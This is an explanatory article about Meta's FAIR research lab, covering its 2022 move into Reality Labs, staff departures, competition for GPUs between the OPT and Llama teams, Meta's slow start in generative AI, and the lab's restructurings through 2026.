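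In April 2022, two months before Bosworth's announcement, CNBC reported that at least four prominent researchers had recently left Meta AI. According to Baystreet.ca, Douwe Kiela left in December 2021, Ahmad Beirami in January 2022, and Edward Grefenstette, who led the work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), in February. Heinrich Küttler, a research engineering manager, had just joined the start-up Inflection AI. Karl Hermann, an entrepreneur who had worked at DeepMind, told CNBC that the true number might be half a dozen and that Meta's London office had lost most of its top researchers in six weeks.

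According to Karaahmetovic's summary of its story, CNBC found no single reason for the departures. Some researchers expected another big lab to suit their careers or research better. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was not surprised. He said that Zuckerberg had "gone all Meta now" and that the company had never invested properly in London.

Lawrence was an outsider, but his remark suggests how Goldman could be partly right. Researchers who disliked the company's turn to the metaverse in October 2021 had a reason to leave months before FAIR joined Reality Labs. The move may then have persuaded others who were already unhappy to leave. CNBC also reported that more people planned to leave in the following weeks, so some who left around June had probably decided to go before they heard about the move.

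Departures from Meta might also follow its yearly performance reviews, as Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer and researcher, suggested to Fortune (2024). He was talking about a later group of departures, but the cluster in early 2022 fits the pattern.

Meta's company-wide layoffs in November 2022 make later departure numbers harder to interpret, because researchers who had left by 2023 may have been laid off rather than resigned. The Wall Street Journal counted six of the 14 Llama authors and eight of the 19 OPT authors as gone by mid-2023, but *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?* makes clear that these counts include both people Meta laid off and people who took other jobs.

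The move cannot have caused the departures of the previous winter, though it may have added to later ones. Showing that it prompted "many" departures would require monthly counts of FAIR's resignations, which Meta has not published. There is no sign of a collapse in the lab's size. Turck put it at roughly 300 researchers in 2020, and Goldman cited a Financial Times figure of around 1,000 employees in 2025, although the second number may include engineers and support staff.

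### Did the research turn toward the metaverse?

Bosworth had promised that FAIR would keep its charter, and most of the lab's prominent releases over the next year had little to do with headsets. In July 2022 it released a model that translates among 200 languages, part of a project Meta had presented in February. In November it published the predicted structures of more than 600 million proteins, as well as Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in the board game Diplomacy.

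Segment Anything, released in April 2023, outlines any object in a picture. Glasses could use it to pick out whatever the wearer is looking at, but it is just as useful in other products. According to AI Engineer, the fashion app Alta Daily uses it to remove the backgrounds from photographs of people's clothes.

FAIR came closest to its new division's business with Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos released in December 2023. Volunteers cooked, danced and repaired bicycles while cameras around them and research glasses on their faces filmed the same actions. Such recordings could help future glasses guide a wearer through a task. FAIR made the collection with 15 universities and the Reality Labs team that developed the glasses, but the project took two years, so it began before the two teams were in the same division.

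Research projects often take a year or more, so FAIR's 2022 releases mostly reflect decisions it made under Pesenti. Its releases from late 2023 are better evidence of whether joining Reality Labs changed its research, and by then the pressure on the lab was coming from ChatGPT rather than the metaverse. These few famous releases give no reason to think that Reality Labs took over FAIR's agenda, though there may have been a smaller shift among the lab's many other papers.

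### OPT, Llama and the contest for computing power

In May 2022, a month before the reorganization, a mostly US-based team at FAIR released OPT-175B. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training), about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. A team in Paris then began work on Llama, a smaller model. Smaller models cost less to run, and with enough training text they can match much larger ones. The Llama paper later reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests.

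Both teams needed the same scarce GPUs. According to McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, a summary of a September 2023 report by The Information, the Paris researchers felt they were getting too little computing power compared with the OPT team, and taking the dispute up the chain of command did not end the resentment. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business divided up computing power about once a month. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others.

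The two teams belonged to the same lab, so they would have competed for GPUs under Pesenti as well. Being in a hardware division might have weakened FAIR's case when leaders from across the company met to allocate GPUs, but there is no direct evidence of this. The whole company was short of GPUs, and ads, feeds and Reels took nearly all the capacity.

Antoine Bordes resigned about a week before Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023. McKay describes him as the head of FAIR in Paris, overworked and burned out from keeping California hours. Under the June 2022 plan, Bordes also managed the whole lab with Pineau, which may explain the hours. If so, the reorganization contributed to his resignation. His exit deepened the division between the American and French teams, and people left both. Meta eventually dropped OPT and assigned members of both teams to Llama 2.

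By September 2023, more than half of the 14 Llama authors had left, according to the opening of a report by The Information, which Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) reproduced. The report attributed many of the departures from the Llama project to bitterness over computing power. A Slashdot reader who checked LinkedIn found that only four of the authors had left. The higher figure is more likely, since The Information relied on people with direct knowledge and the Wall Street Journal had already counted six departures.

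Other employers also had a lot to offer. Two Llama authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded Mistral AI, a French start-up worth $6 billion by 2025, and Armand Joulin went to Apple. McKay points out that every author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, had left Google. Google lost them without putting its researchers in a headset division, so Meta would probably have lost some of its language-model specialists under any structure.

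Accounts differ on who made Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR, while Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits the GenAI group that Meta had formed that February. The Llama 2 paper indicates that people from FAIR began the work and that the GenAI group, which had taken several researchers from FAIR, finished it. The paper gives its authors' affiliation as GenAI, but Hugo Touvron is the first author of both Llama papers, and the acknowledgements thank four members of the original team, including Joulin, Lample and Lacroix, for helping to start the work. Goldman reports that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri then took over Llama, leaving FAIR with little role in it.

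### Why did Meta start slowly in generative AI?

FAIR had built large language models before ChatGPT appeared, yet Meta had no major product based on them. The Wall Street Journal asked more than a dozen current and former employees why. Some blamed LeCun, saying anonymously that researchers working on language models struggled to get computing power and engineers because he was unenthusiastic about the technology.

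LeCun openly argues that language models will not reach human-level reasoning and planning, because a system that learns mainly from text does not acquire a good model of the physical world. He had given up the daily management of FAIR in 2018. His doubts may have reduced support for the language teams, but they did not prevent the lab from building both OPT and Llama while he was its most famous scientist.

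The employees also said that Meta preferred to hire scientists rather than engineers, and that its computing power often went to individual researchers' pet projects instead of a common plan. Researchers valued the freedom this gave them. One who left in 2021 told Goldman that at FAIR "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it". This arrangement works well when projects need little computing power. Once a single language model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, giving chips to small projects delays the large ones.

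Reuters' findings on Meta's data centers suggest that the chip shortage would have slowed a focused lab too. The shortage also made the other problems worse, because with plenty of GPUs, leaders could have given both OPT and Llama what they needed and still had room for pet projects.

The last explanation is caution. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot, and in November it released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Both produced false statements, and Meta withdrew them amid controversy. It took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also produced false statements. After years of criticism over the social effects of Facebook and Instagram, Meta had more reason than a young company to fear another scandal. When it released Llama in February 2023, it offered the model only to approved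 researchers for non-commercial use. Llama 2 was the first version that most businesses could use.

Scarce chips and scattered projects explain more of the delay than caution does, and both problems began before FAIR moved to Reality Labs. Caution explains why Meta held back a public chatbot, but not why the OPT and Llama teams had to compete for GPUs.

### Should a research lab be close to products?

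Several former FAIR researchers regretted how the lab changed after it joined Reality Labs. One who left in 2023 told Goldman that FAIR "at its peak circa 2019 was a very special place", and that Zuckerberg now clearly valued the GenAI group more. Others said that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams; Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. They dated the worst of the decline to January 2024, when Meta brought FAIR and the GenAI group together, rather than to the 2022 move. The researcher who left in 2021 saw the same trend at Google and Microsoft, where more and more people had to work on generative AI.

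Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, had no such regrets. He told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities unconditional funding, and that industrial labs should work closely with product teams so that each learns quickly from the other. He thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears". His argument supports Bosworth's treatment of the applied teams much better than his treatment of FAIR, which Bosworth moved away from most of the products that used its work.

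Universities could not have paid for much of this research, which is the weak point in Meijer's proposal. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral work at FAIR in 2019 and now runs Lightning AI, recalled the job as a professor's work with far more computing power and much better pay. He called that period a "honeymoon" and considered the return to products natural.

LeCun thought the GenAI group helped FAIR, unlike the researchers who felt it had displaced them. In April 2025, less than a year before he left Meta, he told Goldman that a separate product group allowed FAIR to return to long-term research. He called this "a new beginning", devoted to advanced machine intelligence (AMI), his term for machines that understand the world, reason and plan as efficiently as animals and people do. His reasoning is sound as long as someone protects the research lab's budget, because a product group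 that takes over the urgent work can also take the chips and the best engineers, as the former employees said had happened.

### From Reality Labs to Meta Superintelligence Labs

FAIR's position changed repeatedly after it left Reality Labs.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | FAIR moved from Bosworth to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, who already oversaw the GenAI group |
| May 2025 | FAIR stayed separate from the new AI product and AGI Foundations units, but its multimedia team joined AGI Foundations |
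| June 2025 | FAIR joined Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang |
| August 2025 | Wang made FAIR one of four teams in that organization, with Rob Fergus as its head |
| October 2025 | Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR |

FAIR remained a separate unit after the January 2024 change, which press reports described as a merger. Cox told employees that he wanted a single research portfolio and plan, with Llama as the main route to artificial general intelligence, according to Contxto's *Meta Restructures AI Division, FAIR Now Under Chief Product Officer* (2024). Pesenti had rejected the term "artificial general intelligence", but Zuckerberg adopted it as a goal, partly to recruit and keep the best researchers. He told The Verge that they wanted to work on more ambitious problems.

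Pineau announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. That June, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to his memo, as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), it would hold "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab for the next generation of models. Its head, Wang, had run the data-labeling company Scale AI and was not a computer scientist. Researchers and product teams were under one chief, as they had been under Pesenti, though most ranking and ads engineers remained elsewhere.

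The August division was Meta's fourth restructuring of its AI work in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that Wang led TBD Lab, which took charge of the large language models, while FAIR kept longer-term research. The October cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. In a memo quoted in Nusca's (2025) *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, Wang argued that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

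In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and found a start-up. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) notes that he had reported to Wang rather than Cox since the summer. Meta was also investing heavily in language models, which he considered a dead end toward human-level AI. He named the new company AMI Labs, after the goal he had set for FAIR that spring.

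In 2026 Fergus was leading FAIR's longer-term research inside Wang's organization, and the lab still published papers, code and models. Some of its work continued in the direction LeCun had favored. V-JEPA 2, for example, learns from video to predict what will happen next, and researchers have used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects without training them for that task.

Bosworth gave his own explanation of Meta's difficulties in a July 2026 interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said a lab normally has some people improving its current model and others looking for entirely new approaches. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta used up all the ideas it had been saving and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it started building Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that activates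 only part of a model for each piece of text.

FAIR's job had been to look for new approaches, so this account fits the former employees' complaint that Meta neglected exploratory research. It also shows a gap in the division of labor that LeCun had welcomed. FAIR could pursue world models while the product group built the next Llama, leaving nobody with enough time to work out what language models needed after that.

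Bosworth admitted that Meta had not been focused enough. He said the company had thought of AI as "just one of many bets" until Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. Zuckerberg decided only then that AI was foundational to the whole company and began getting the computing power and researchers it needed. Bosworth had been chief technology officer throughout, and FAIR had spent 19 months in his division, Reality Labs, whose headsets and glasses were another of those bets.
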